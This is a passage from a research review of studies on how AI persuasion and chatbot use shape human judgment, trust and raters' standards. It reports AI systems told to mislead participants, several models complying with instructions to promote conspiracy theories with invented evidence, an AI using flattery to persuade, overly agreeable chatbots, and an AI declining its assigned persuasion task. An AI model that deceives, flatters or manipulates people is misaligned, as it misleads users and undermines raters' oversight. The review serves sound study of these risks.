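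Feedback didn't always protect people. On the last question of the third experiment, the AI argued for a false answer, and everyone who switched moved from a right answer to a wrong one. Two-thirds of those who had seen the AI proved right four times switched, compared with 38% of those who had heard the same four arguments without learning the answers. The AI's good record gave people a sensible reason to trust it, and that trust made them easier to mislead. A rater who has checked a model's answers for months and found them sound may be easier to mislead for the same reason.

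Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is easier to lose than to gain. When people felt unsure about a question, nearly everyone followed the AI even without evidence of its record, which supports this conclusion. The rise from 38% to 67% fits less well, because it suggests that people who were confident in their own answers trusted the AI more after seeing it proved right. An exploratory comparison in a fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, also suggested that a good record made the AI more persuasive. Perhaps trust can grow only when people have a firm opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's.

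The feedback had a similar effect when the AI gave only a one-line hint naming an answer. With feedback, 25% of people followed the hint if earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People seem able to learn how reliable a source is without a conversation, as long as they find out when it was wrong.

### Why disagreement teaches so little

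A participant who got no feedback could still see that the AI disagreed with her. Whether this tells her anything about the AI depends on how good she is at such questions herself. Suppose she thinks the AI is right with probability a, she is right with probability p, and their errors are unrelated. On a question with two options, one of them must be right if they disagree, so

P(AI right, given disagreement) = a(1 − p) / (a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p)

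If she is no better than a coin toss, p is 0.5 and the result is a, her original estimate, so after the disagreement she should still think the AI has an 80% chance of being right. If she is right 90% of the time on this kind of question, the chance that the AI is right falls to about 31%, so she has good reason to trust it less. With feedback, she learns for certain whether the AI was right, however much or little she knows herself.

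The experiments by Jones and colleagues were close to the first case. People were right about half the time, and even when they were at least 90% confident, 45% of their answers were wrong. The researchers had each AI agree with the participant in two of the first four conversations and disagree in the other two. The helpful AI contradicted people's confident mistakes and the unhelpful one contradicted their confident right answers, but these disagreements must have felt much the same to participants, who could not have told which AI was better by counting them.

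The AI's arguments gave people some evidence of whether it was reliable. In the third experiment, people without feedback who disagreed with the AI in the early conversations switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But those who had resisted its bad arguments were no more suspicious of it later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

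People can sometimes judge an adviser without feedback. Jones and colleagues describe earlier research in which people guessed the dates of historical events and learned to rely less on poor human advisers. An adviser who dated the US constitution to 1450, for example, would be obviously unreliable. Two-option questions don't provide this kind of clue because both options usually look plausible, and an AI that can explain its answer may make even a strange one seem reasonable.

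This makes missing feedback a serious problem for everyday use. Someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a leaking tap will soon find out whether the advice was good, but someone who asks whether to change careers may wait years, and even then won't know how the other choice would have turned out. When people ask a chatbot something because they can't judge the answer themselves, they also learn least from disagreeing with it.

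Raters face the same difficulty when they judge answers to questions with no agreed solution, and they can't establish that an answer is correct by agreeing with other raters.

The difference between feedback and payment also helps explain the earlier results. Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants without giving them feedback and got modest improvements, while Jones and colleagues gave feedback without payment and saw large changes in how much people relied on the AI. Feedback probably caused much of the effect in Shaw and Nave's third experiment too, although the tasks were too different for a firm comparison.

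Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment learned from feedback that the AI had been wrong, but not why. Those who encountered the AI that was always wrong thought it was about as likely to have made mistakes as to have been told to argue for wrong answers. The researchers had instructed it to mislead them. An overseer who can't tell these cases apart might correct one false answer without noticing that the system is working against them.

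### Whether it helps to be right

If true claims are easier to defend, people could do fairly well without feedback, as long as they listen to the arguments. Mercier's account of human judgment gives some reason to hope so. Jones and colleagues combined their four experiments and found that truth helped the AI only if the other person was already confident. At 50% confidence, an AI defending a true answer was about 1 percentage point more likely to succeed than one defending a false answer. At 90% confidence, the advantage was about 17 points.

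People were less likely to give in to the AI when they were more confident, and nearly all of this difference came from those who were right to begin with. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, their estimated chance of giving in fell from 82% to 60%. Among people who were wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%. Confidence based on knowledge therefore seems to offer some protection, but participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers.

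The one-line hints showed no sign of being more persuasive when they were true. People who disagreed with a hint adopted its answer 25% of the time when it was true and 32% when it was false. Something in the conversations must have helped people notice false claims, perhaps the chance to ask questions and spot a contradiction. The chatbot's smooth replies often overcame people's doubts, but this result weakens the idea that they always do.

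The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions. On the last question, the human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, respectively, though the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. The human advisers did worst, at 26%, when they had to defend a false answer they had rejected earlier. People may find it hard to argue well for something they believe is false, which gives listeners a clue. An AI may not have this weakness, and it can find a plausible argument for almost anything.

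Those questions had definite answers that few people care deeply about, such as how smooth a billiard ball is. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on more contentious claims, with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued either for or against the theory. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the AI argued for it.

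In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by an average of 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version had almost the same effect in the second experiment, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. In both experiments, people rated the AI's arguments as better when it argued for the theory, even though far more of its claims were false in that case. They had chosen theories they found partly believable, which may have made them more receptive to arguments in favour.

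Truth had some advantages that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. After a further conversation, in which an AI told people they had been misled and corrected the false claims, they were on average about 6 points less convinced than at the start. So people could still respond to corrections, but they may have been deferring to the second AI much as they had to the first.

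### When the AI has to stick to the facts

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. They gave the participants no such instruction. Arguments for conspiracy theories now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguments against them still lowered it by 11.0 points.

Part of the change came from the AI refusing its task. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to support a theory, it didn't try to, and often argued against the theory once it began listing accurate facts. Belief fell by an average of 14 points in those conversations. In the others, the AI's effect was still about two-thirds as large as before. It had fewer false claims to offer, but it could choose suggestive facts and leave out the context that would have made them harmless.

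Accurate statements can therefore still create a false impression. In the first three experiments, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. A user or rater who looked up each statement in such a conversation might find no errors and still come away with a false belief. They would have to ask what the AI had left out to catch the problem.

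In the fourth experiment, the researchers told four models, then among the most advanced, to promote the theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points. People's own checking was not enough to protect them from the three models that complied, so their safety depended on which model they talked to.

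People were more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believed privately. After hearing arguments against the conspiracy theory, many moved away from it when asked to write a social media post, and the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After arguments for the theory from Claude, Gemini or Grok, that proportion rose by only 4 to 9 points, although private belief had moved about as much as it did after arguments against the theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry about spreading something false. The posts were hypothetical, but the result suggests that people may require more evidence to endorse a claim publicly than to believe it. If so, a rater who has to defend a verdict to colleagues might apply a stricter standard than one who clicks a button in private.

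The conversations also affected belief in conspiracy theories the AI hadn't mentioned, raising it when the AI argued for a theory and lowering it when the AI argued against one. This could have happened without any change in people's standards, because many conspiracy theories share a premise, such as that governments routinely hide their crimes, and a person who accepts that premise has a reason to believe several of them.

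### Why people may not argue back

Checking an argument partly means objecting to it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself either as an AI or as a person. People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, used "but" and "however" less often and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They were also more persuaded. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in arguing with a machine they can't persuade. But arguing makes people think of reasons for their opinion, which strengthens it.

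Three other results support this explanation. The AI lost some of its advantage when the researchers told participants that it could be persuaded, and when they gave participants the goal of persuading it. The AI also lost its advantage when it sent a single message that people couldn't answer, because nobody could argue with either kind of partner. This would help explain why people in the labelling experiment by Nahar and colleagues, who read finished comments, weren't more lenient towards comments labelled as AI.

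The data from Jones and colleagues offer less support. In their fourth experiment, nobody told participants whether their adviser was human. About half of those who had a human adviser thought it was an AI, and this belief made no significant difference to how often they gave in. However, those participants judged for themselves what they were talking to, perhaps partly from how the conversation went, whereas Tomaino's experiments assigned the identity in advance. They also discussed factual questions, on which people may care less about winning.

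Jones and colleagues' participants asked probing questions in about half of the conversations but openly disagreed in only 31%. The AI was more likely to succeed when it flattered them, even after the researchers controlled for its other tactics. The researchers did not vary flattery at random, so the AI may sometimes have flattered people because they were already starting to agree.

In all these experiments, the AI often challenged what people thought, but everyday chatbots may do this too rarely. Stanford (2026) reports a study published in *Science* in which overly agreeable AI made people more certain that they were right in personal conflicts, and they still preferred it. A user who hears only agreement never has to defend her view and has little reason to check it.

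### Who holds out against wrong answers

Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who did better on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed hard thinking, were less likely to follow them. This is partly to be expected on reasoning problems, since someone who can work out that the ball costs 5 cents doesn't need to rely on the chatbot.

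But in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who enjoyed hard thinking more were also harder for the AI to persuade. The effect was small, at about 4 percentage points for a difference of one standard deviation. Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability got more of the initial questions right, but the AI persuaded them just as easily. Knowing a subject fairly well may not help much if a person doesn't take the trouble to follow the argument.

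Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, but frequent users were harder to persuade. If regular use made people less critical, frequent users should have been easier to persuade. They may have caught chatbots in more mistakes, the kind of feedback that made Jones and colleagues' participants more cautious, or they may have been harder to persuade before they ever used a chatbot.

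## Studies that look for lasting change in users

Someone who copies a chatbot's answer may judge arguments just as well as before once the chatbot is gone. To show that AI has changed people's standards, researchers have to find a difference in how people judge without it, preferably months later and on questions the AI didn't help with. Few studies come close. In some experiments, researchers take the AI away partway through, or record each person's own verdict before the AI answers. Other researchers ask people how carefully they check, or look for traces of AI in people's speech.

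### Sad faces and a biased partner

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people pick up an AI's bias by working with it. They showed people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but the first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on those answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

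The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were so inconsistent. If answers are random except that 53% are "sad", the best prediction is "sad" every time. A network trained on such answers did that, while one trained on accurate answers with the same slight bias kept the bias at 3 points.

Another 50 people then judged 150 groups alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They judged 300 more groups with the AI, each time giving their own answer, seeing the AI's, and then having the chance to change theirs. Their first answers matter most because they gave them before seeing the AI's answer for that group, so they couldn't have copied it. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last.

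Glickman and Sharot also varied where the partner's answers came from and what participants believed about them.

| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" first answers | Changed their answer when the partner disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| AI | A person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | A person | 0.9 points (could be chance) | 11% |

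People gave in about equally often to any partner they believed was an AI, whether or not it really was one. But their own judgment drifted more than twice as far when the answers did come from the AI, which was more biased than the human partners. So how often people give in to an AI during an experiment may be a poor guide to how much their own judgment will change. The table also suggests that people with a human partner avoided the drift partly because that partner had little bias.

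In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points raised their estimates by about 2 points, and by about 5 in a longer follow-up. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the biased one had influenced them just as much.

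The drift towards "sad" resembles a lower threshold for calling a face sad, and it affected faces the AI had not yet classified. But the AI was still giving a new answer after every trial, and nobody tested the participants after it stopped. Before they saw the AI's answers, participants had a slight bias towards "sad" that disappeared with practice, and a bias picked up from an AI might fade in the same way.

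One of the experiments did test people after their contact with AI had ended. The image generator Stable Diffusion had produced white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Participants chose the person most likely to be a financial manager from six photographs, looked at some of the AI's pictures for a second and a half at a time, and then chose again. They chose white men 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterward. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead chose white men 28% of the time before and 27% afterward.

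This shows that an effect can last at least briefly after the exposure ends, though Glickman and Sharot say nobody yet knows how long such effects last. The pictures may have changed only what people believed about financial managers, much as a misleading article would, and not how they weigh evidence.

### Confidence that outlasts the AI

In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people used facts such as age and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and said how sure they were, from 51% to 100%. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%. People working alone were right about 64% of the time.

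The researchers measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's. Someone who averaged 70% in the first stage had a gap of 10.4 points, which would shrink to 5.4 if her average rose to 75%. The typical gap shrank by 0.42 standard deviations when the AI was introduced. After the AI was removed, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. The results did not clearly differ between people who took advice from the AI and people who only watched it decide.

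Feedback seemed to help here too. Among people who never learned whether their predictions were right, the gap was 0.41 standard deviations smaller in the last stage than at the start. Among those who found out after every prediction, the remaining change was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

Most participants started out overconfident, though less confident than the AI, so moving towards its level of confidence made their calibration worse. More accurate people were also slightly more confident in the first stage, but not in the later stages.

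The result is less certain than it looks because the experiment had no group that worked without AI throughout. Practice alone might make people more confident, and because most of them started below 80%, any general rise would look like a move towards the AI. Li and colleagues reply that some people who started above the AI's level became less confident. But this could happen without any AI, because someone whose first average is unusually high will tend to be closer to the middle the next time. A better test would give some participants an AI that is only 60% confident. If people pick up an AI's confidence, that group should end up less confident than the others.

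Even if the effect is real, feeling more confident is different from accepting weaker evidence, though either would make a person suspend judgment less often. Added confidence can make people less likely to defer to AI. Participants with a larger gap between their confidence and their accuracy tended to reject more of the AI's predictions, both correct and incorrect.

The AI in this experiment was a simple prediction program that showed percentages and gave no reasons. A chatbot might have a stronger effect, because it explains itself, or a weaker one, because it seldom states its confidence as a number.

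### What people say about their own checking

Surveys can cover months of ordinary use, which laboratory experiments can't. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of that use. Respondents said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples.

People were less likely to report thinking critically about a task when they were confident that the AI could do it. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds. If someone had a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking on one task, her predicted chance on a similar task would be about 43% if she rated the AI one point higher, and 27% if she rated it two points higher. People were more likely to report critical thinking when they were confident in their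 own ability.

This might mean that trust in AI makes people careless. Carelessness might also sustain trust, because people who don't check an AI's work never find its mistakes. Or an easy task might explain both, since the AI is likely to do it well and there is little to think about. One respondent had ChatGPT make a passage sound more professional and said that critical thinking "didn't feel relevant". Another used it for documents that a pharmacist has to submit for review, and double-checked them because a mistake might lead to her suspension. The two respondents could easily have had the same standards. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not establish causation.

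The results fit the idea that checking depends on the task. After the researchers controlled for how much people trusted AI with a particular task, people's general trust in AI had no clear relationship with whether they reported thinking critically. A general decline in someone's standards would presumably lead her to check less on every task, while someone with good standards and limited time would check where she expected mistakes.

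Self-reports pose another problem because people judge their critical thinking by their own idea of what it involves. Someone who once compared three sources and now considers a quick read enough may truthfully report thinking critically both times. Lee and colleagues also noticed that respondents sometimes confused less effort with less critical thinking, especially when they were satisfied with the AI's answer. Their survey ran only once and included no one who avoided AI, so it can't show whether anybody used to check more.

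Lee and colleagues nevertheless give a reason to worry about the long run. They cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automating routine cases deprives people of the practice they need for the exceptions. On this view, skipping checks on unimportant emails is sensible each time but may leave a person worse at checking a contract. The survey can't test this, but a study that followed people over time could.

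A narrower question is whether people open the sources behind an AI's answer. In a 2026 report by the Reuters Institute, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original sources. According to Press Gazette, the figure was 56% in South Korea and 26% in Denmark.

The Decoder instead stresses that only 4% of all respondents say they often or always click through from chatbots, compared with 19% for search engines, but the low figure mostly reflects how few people use chatbots for news. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, cites the report's finding that 10% do so each week, and 42% of 10% is about 4%. Among chatbot users who do click, 44% say they want to verify facts and 43% to check the source, much higher shares than among people who click from search engines or social media.

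These numbers aren't evidence that chatbot users have given up checking, although they may overstate how often users check. They aren't evidence of a change either, because a search engine user has to click on a result to read the article, whereas a chatbot user already has an answer.

### Words that people pick up from ChatGPT

Researchers can avoid self-report by looking at what people do. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", in unscripted podcasts. They chose speech because a writer may paste in a word she would never use herself. They have since extended the work to about 825,000 episodes, some as recent as April 2026.

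To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers combined other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcasts than expected. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, with none in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly.

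Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

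Conversations with chatbots do influence people, usually without their noticing. But people can pick up words from a source without accepting its arguments. Someone who often argues with flat-earthers may start to say "globe-earther" and still be sure that the Earth is round. Borrowing a word also does no harm, since "mug" and "cup" are equally correct, whereas a person who lowers her standards for judging arguments will sooner or later believe something false. And a podcaster who says "delve" may have picked it up from other people without ever using a chatbot.

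What happened to "delve" is another reason for caution. Its use peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a general sample. By then it was a well-known sign of AI writing, and newer models had largely stopped overusing it. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less ridicule, stayed more common. People may resist an influence once they can recognise it, as employers on Freelancer.com seem to have done with polished cover letters. A change in what counts as a good argument would be harder to recognise than a change in vocabulary.

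The podcast recordings might contain better evidence about standards than word counts do. Researchers could measure how often hosts ask guests how they know something, or how often speakers name a source, and see whether either has changed since 2022. Attributing a change to AI would be hard, because interviewing styles change for many other reasons.

Logs of people's conversations with chatbots give more direct evidence of how people judge answers, since they show whether a user asks for a source, objects, or leaves after the first answer. But a user who says nothing may be copying the answer into an email or checking it in another window, and the logs don't show which. If a user objects less often this year than last, she may have become less critical, or the answers may have contained less to object to. To find out which, researchers would have to grade the answers from both years and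 count how many of the wrong ones she challenged.

### From minutes to months

Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues that followed 994 students for a school term, some of them with a GPT-4 tutor. Students with a plain version of the tutor did 48% better during practice, but when everyone later worked without AI, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version designed to protect learning significantly reduced this harm.

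This effect remained after students no longer had the AI, and it followed a realistic period of use. However, it concerns how well students could solve problems, not how well they could judge someone else's solution. The two are connected, because a student who has learned less will miss more errors in a worked answer even if her standards stay the same.

None of these studies tested how well the same people judged arguments before and after months of using AI. The research workshop summary *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025) describes identifying what causes changes in critical thinking as an "ongoing research direction".

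The simplest study would compare chatbot users with non-users. Both groups are large in the United States, where about half of adults use chatbots, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). But the groups differ in other ways. About three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never use chatbots, and most non-users give possible inaccuracy as one of their reasons. If non-users turned out to judge arguments more strictly, they may have done so before chatbots became available.

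Random assignment would solve this. Among the non-users surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues, 5% thought they were highly likely to use a chatbot within a year, and another 16% thought it somewhat likely. Researchers could recruit such people, give half of them a subscription and reasons to use it every day, and pay the rest to wait six months. Both groups would take a test, without access to AI, at the start, after six months, and after several more weeks in which nobody used AI.

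The test would consist of short arguments by human writers, some sound and some flawed, on topics that participants had not discussed with the chatbot. Half of each kind would be fluent and half clumsy, and participants could answer "I can't tell". If regular use lowers people's threshold for accepting an argument, the AI group should come to accept more arguments of every kind. If it makes them give more weight to fluency, they should accept more of the flawed arguments that are fluent and fewer of the sound ones that are clumsy. If the AI group does as well as the others on this test but accepts a chatbot's errors in a separate one, its members are probably deferring to the chatbot. Researchers could add a questionnaire such as the one in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), but on its own it would have the same weakness as other self-reports.

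Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose AI use lowers scores by a fifth of a standard deviation, a little less than the estimated effect of early television on Italian children's numeracy. The standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a difference gives:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 390

Testing people at the start would reduce this to about 200, if first and last scores correlate at 0.7. But some people in the AI group would lose interest, and some in the other group would start using chatbots anyway. If that halved the average difference between the groups, the study would need four times as many people, or about 800 in each.

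Six months may also be too short, and adults who are willing to start using chatbots may not respond as children or enthusiasts do. The study may soon be impossible to run on younger people, because researchers can't take a "before" measurement of someone who has already started. Gottfried and colleagues found that at most about four in ten US adults under 50 don't use chatbots, and that the share of all adults who use ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in a year.

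## Records of how raters' standards have moved

Two teams have measured changes in how people judge AI output, one using votes on a public website and the other using two surveys weeks apart. Both had people judge something that stayed the same, so that a change in the verdicts would suggest a change in the judges.

### Votes on models that did not change

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena, is a website where anyone can compare language models for free. A visitor types a question, and two unnamed models chosen by the site answer it. The visitor then votes for the first answer, the second, a tie, or both being bad. Picking the better answer is a relative judgment, but the last option is an absolute one, which LMArena says is for answers that "aren't up to your standards". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations have little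 influence.

Users often complain that a chatbot has become worse, and sometimes they are right, because companies can change a model without changing its name. Chen and colleagues therefore kept only the 33 dated versions that vendors publish as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0314, and the 73 open models that existed as a single published file. They dropped the other 23 of the site's 129 models, whose names could refer to different versions at different times. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, from May 2023 to August 2024.

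They then compared each pair of models only with itself over time. If the same two models get more "both are bad" votes than they did a year earlier, the cause must be a change in the voters, their questions, or the way the site or the vendors run the models.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, a large increase relative to the average share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, mid-2023 and 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, even though the later votes came only about five months after the earlier ones on average.

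The extra rejections replaced votes for one answer or the other, while ties stayed about as common as before. When people picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, and this share showed no trend in 2024. Between January and August, it could have risen or fallen by about 2 points within the margin of error, while rejections rose by about 14 points. A higher acceptance threshold would produce this pattern, since raising it equally for both answers doesn't affect which one people prefer.

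Preferences looked less steady in 2023. In the first months, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below where it began. Few people were voting then, and only on a small set of early models, so the fall may mean little. But it could also mean that voters were changing how much weight they gave each criterion or getting worse at telling answers apart. The evidence that preferences held steady therefore comes from less than eight months, though those months contain 92% of the votes.

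Chen and colleagues calculated each model's strength from the votes, so the "stronger" model is the one that voters usually prefer. A steady share of wins for that model shows that voters' taste was consistent, but doesn't show that it was good. If voters had always favoured fluent answers over correct ones, the more fluent model would count as stronger and could keep winning just as often.

Across the whole site, the share of votes rejecting both answers hardly changed. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though the models had improved considerably. A typical model from the last month would score about 78% against a typical one from the first, counting a tie as half a win.

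### Other explanations for the harsher votes

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in 28 ways to see whether something other than the voters could explain the rise. The rise was never below 0.97 points a month, and in all but one version it was too large to plausibly be due to chance. The table shows some of these results, along with separate estimates for individual voters and newcomers.

| Votes on the same pair of models | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
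|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of questions | 1.63 |
| Easy English questions without follow-ups | 1.30 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Only votes between the same two changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair more than a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

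People may have started to ask harder questions. This is a serious possibility, because LMArena (2025) found that hard questions and programming questions increased substantially over a few months of 2025. The 2023–2024 log has no text, but a single language model tagged all the questions for difficulty by the same criteria. Adjusting for these tags barely reduced the rise.

Questions could still have become harder in ways that the tags miss. By one standard calculation, unrecorded features of the questions would have to be linked to the date 36 times as strongly as the recorded ones to explain the whole rise. Under a more pessimistic assumption about how much the questions could matter, the figure is only 2.7. The best check would be to compare identical questions over time. On questions marked in the log as recurring often, the rise was 1.61 points a month, but the estimate is too imprecise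 to rule out chance.

A vendor can also run an unchanged model differently, for example by giving it new hidden instructions or a lower length limit. Such changes would usually alter the length of the model's answers, but the rise in rejections was still clear, though smaller, among models whose answers stayed the same length. Changes to the voting page don't explain the rise either. Programmers altered the page 56 times, but rejections kept rising between changes and jumped no more at the eleven biggest changes than at arbitrary dates.

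On 7 August 2024, in the last week of the data, traffic rose by almost a third and the share of "both are bad" votes jumped. These changes remain unexplained. Without that week, the overall rise is 1.56 points a month.

Voters who stayed on the site became stricter, so the change did not come only from sceptics replacing early enthusiasts. Newcomers were stricter too. A first recorded vote in August 2024 was about 12 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than a first recorded vote on the same pair in May 2023. Because these were first recorded votes, the rise is also unlikely to be just a matter of people getting used to the "both are bad" button, which the site had added two days before the data begin.

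The log identifies each "voter" by network address, which weakens its evidence about individuals. Everyone in an office or a student hall may share an address, and the same person may have one address at home and another at work. If one year's students moved out of a hall and stricter ones moved in, the votes from that address would become harsher without anyone changing their standards. Only 6% of the addresses appeared in the log over a span of at least a month, though they cast 29% of the votes on unchanged pairs.

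Given these checks, harder questions and the website probably don't explain the whole rise, but they may explain some of it. The figure of 1.71 points a month is therefore only a rough estimate of how much voters changed.

### Getting used to better AI

Chen and colleagues explain the harsher votes with adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in a 1964 book. According to the theory, people judge things against a reference level that combines their past experiences. Someone who has spent a month in good hotels will find an ordinary room shabby, even if she liked it last year. Similarly, people who get used to better chatbots will think less of an old one that hasn't changed.

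The theory fits the newcomers, who could have used better AI elsewhere before they first voted. It also predicts that the reference level moves slowly, so one impressive answer should make little difference. Chen and colleagues could test this because the site, not the voter, chooses which models appear. Voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher in their next vote.

Other slow changes would fit the data just as well. The average quality of the models on the site rose in almost a straight line, so the data can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over the same months. People may have read more news stories about chatbots' mistakes, or grown bored with the technology. The log also doesn't record how much anyone used AI. Researchers could test the effect of model quality by giving some people a strong chatbot and others a weak one for a while, then having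 everyone rate the same saved answers.

Voters may also have started to read more closely and so noticed more faults. Chen and colleagues count both a higher threshold and closer reading as "pickier", and it is impossible to tell from the votes which one occurred. The difference matters to anyone who relies on human feedback, because a higher threshold makes people reject more answers of every kind, including good ones, whereas closer reading makes them reject mainly the flawed ones.

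In 2024, voters' choices between two answers did not become more random, and the stronger model's share of votes did not move towards one half. Both should have happened if voters had simply become careless.

### Stricter about what

These voters accepted fewer answers, which is good evidence against the common fear that people who use conversational AI will generally lower their threshold for accepting an answer, at least among people who visit a site for comparing models. It is much weaker evidence about what they value, because a voter can reject two answers for lacking sources or for being dull and badly laid out. A voter who had come to demand more polish and less evidence would also look stricter in the log.

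The rise was still 1.60 points a month among logged votes where neither model had refused to answer, so it can't be explained by users losing patience with refusals.

To measure how style affects votes, Arena adds differences in features such as length to the statistical model that ranks the chatbots. This shows how much a longer answer, for instance, tends to gain in votes after accounting for the strength of the two chatbots. Arena reports that these effects were "fairly stable" in its 2025 data. That suggests no rapid shift towards length or formatting, but the analysis covers only April to July, and it doesn't measure how much voters cared about accuracy or sources.

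LMArena released the full text of 140,000 conversations in which users voted on the answers. Experts could mark the factual errors in a sample and calculate how often voters rejected wrong answers and how often they rejected correct but clumsily worded ones. A similar sample from later years would show whether voters were becoming stricter about accuracy or about wording.

The results may not apply to most chatbot users. Arena's voters chose to spend time comparing models and saw many different ones, whereas someone who always uses the same chatbot sees one answer at a time and may have less reason to expect more. The votes also end in August 2024. Models have improved a lot since then, and standards may have kept rising with them or levelled off.

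### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, followed a smaller group whose identities were certain. They recruited 63 researchers at Duke University, including 21 professors, and had each rate seven research ideas written in the same format. An AI system produced six of the ideas, and the seventh came from a recent published paper close to the researcher's field. Days or weeks later, the researchers rated a second set of six AI ideas and the same human idea, without knowing that anything would be repeated. They gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and eight narrower scores for qualities such as originality and clarity.

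On average, the repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher the second time, which could be chance (P = 0.12). An earlier analysis of 57 people, which excluded three others for extreme inconsistency, found a rise of 0.61 points that was unlikely to be chance (P = 0.005). In the newer analysis, the team tried eight ways of handling outliers. The rise ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 points and was statistically significant in only one of them. The word "drifts" in the title is therefore stronger than the current results support.

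The inconsistency of individual scientists is much clearer. The overall scores had a reliability of 0.59, on a scale where 1 would mean that everyone gave the repeated idea the same score both times. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the typical error in a single score at about 1.59 points. From this they calculated how far one person's score must move before it is safe to say, with 95% confidence, that her opinion has changed:

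smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × 1.59 ≈ 4.4 points

The √2 accounts for the error in both scores. If a scientist gives an idea 4 out of 10 in March and 8 in April, the difference may just be ordinary inconsistency.

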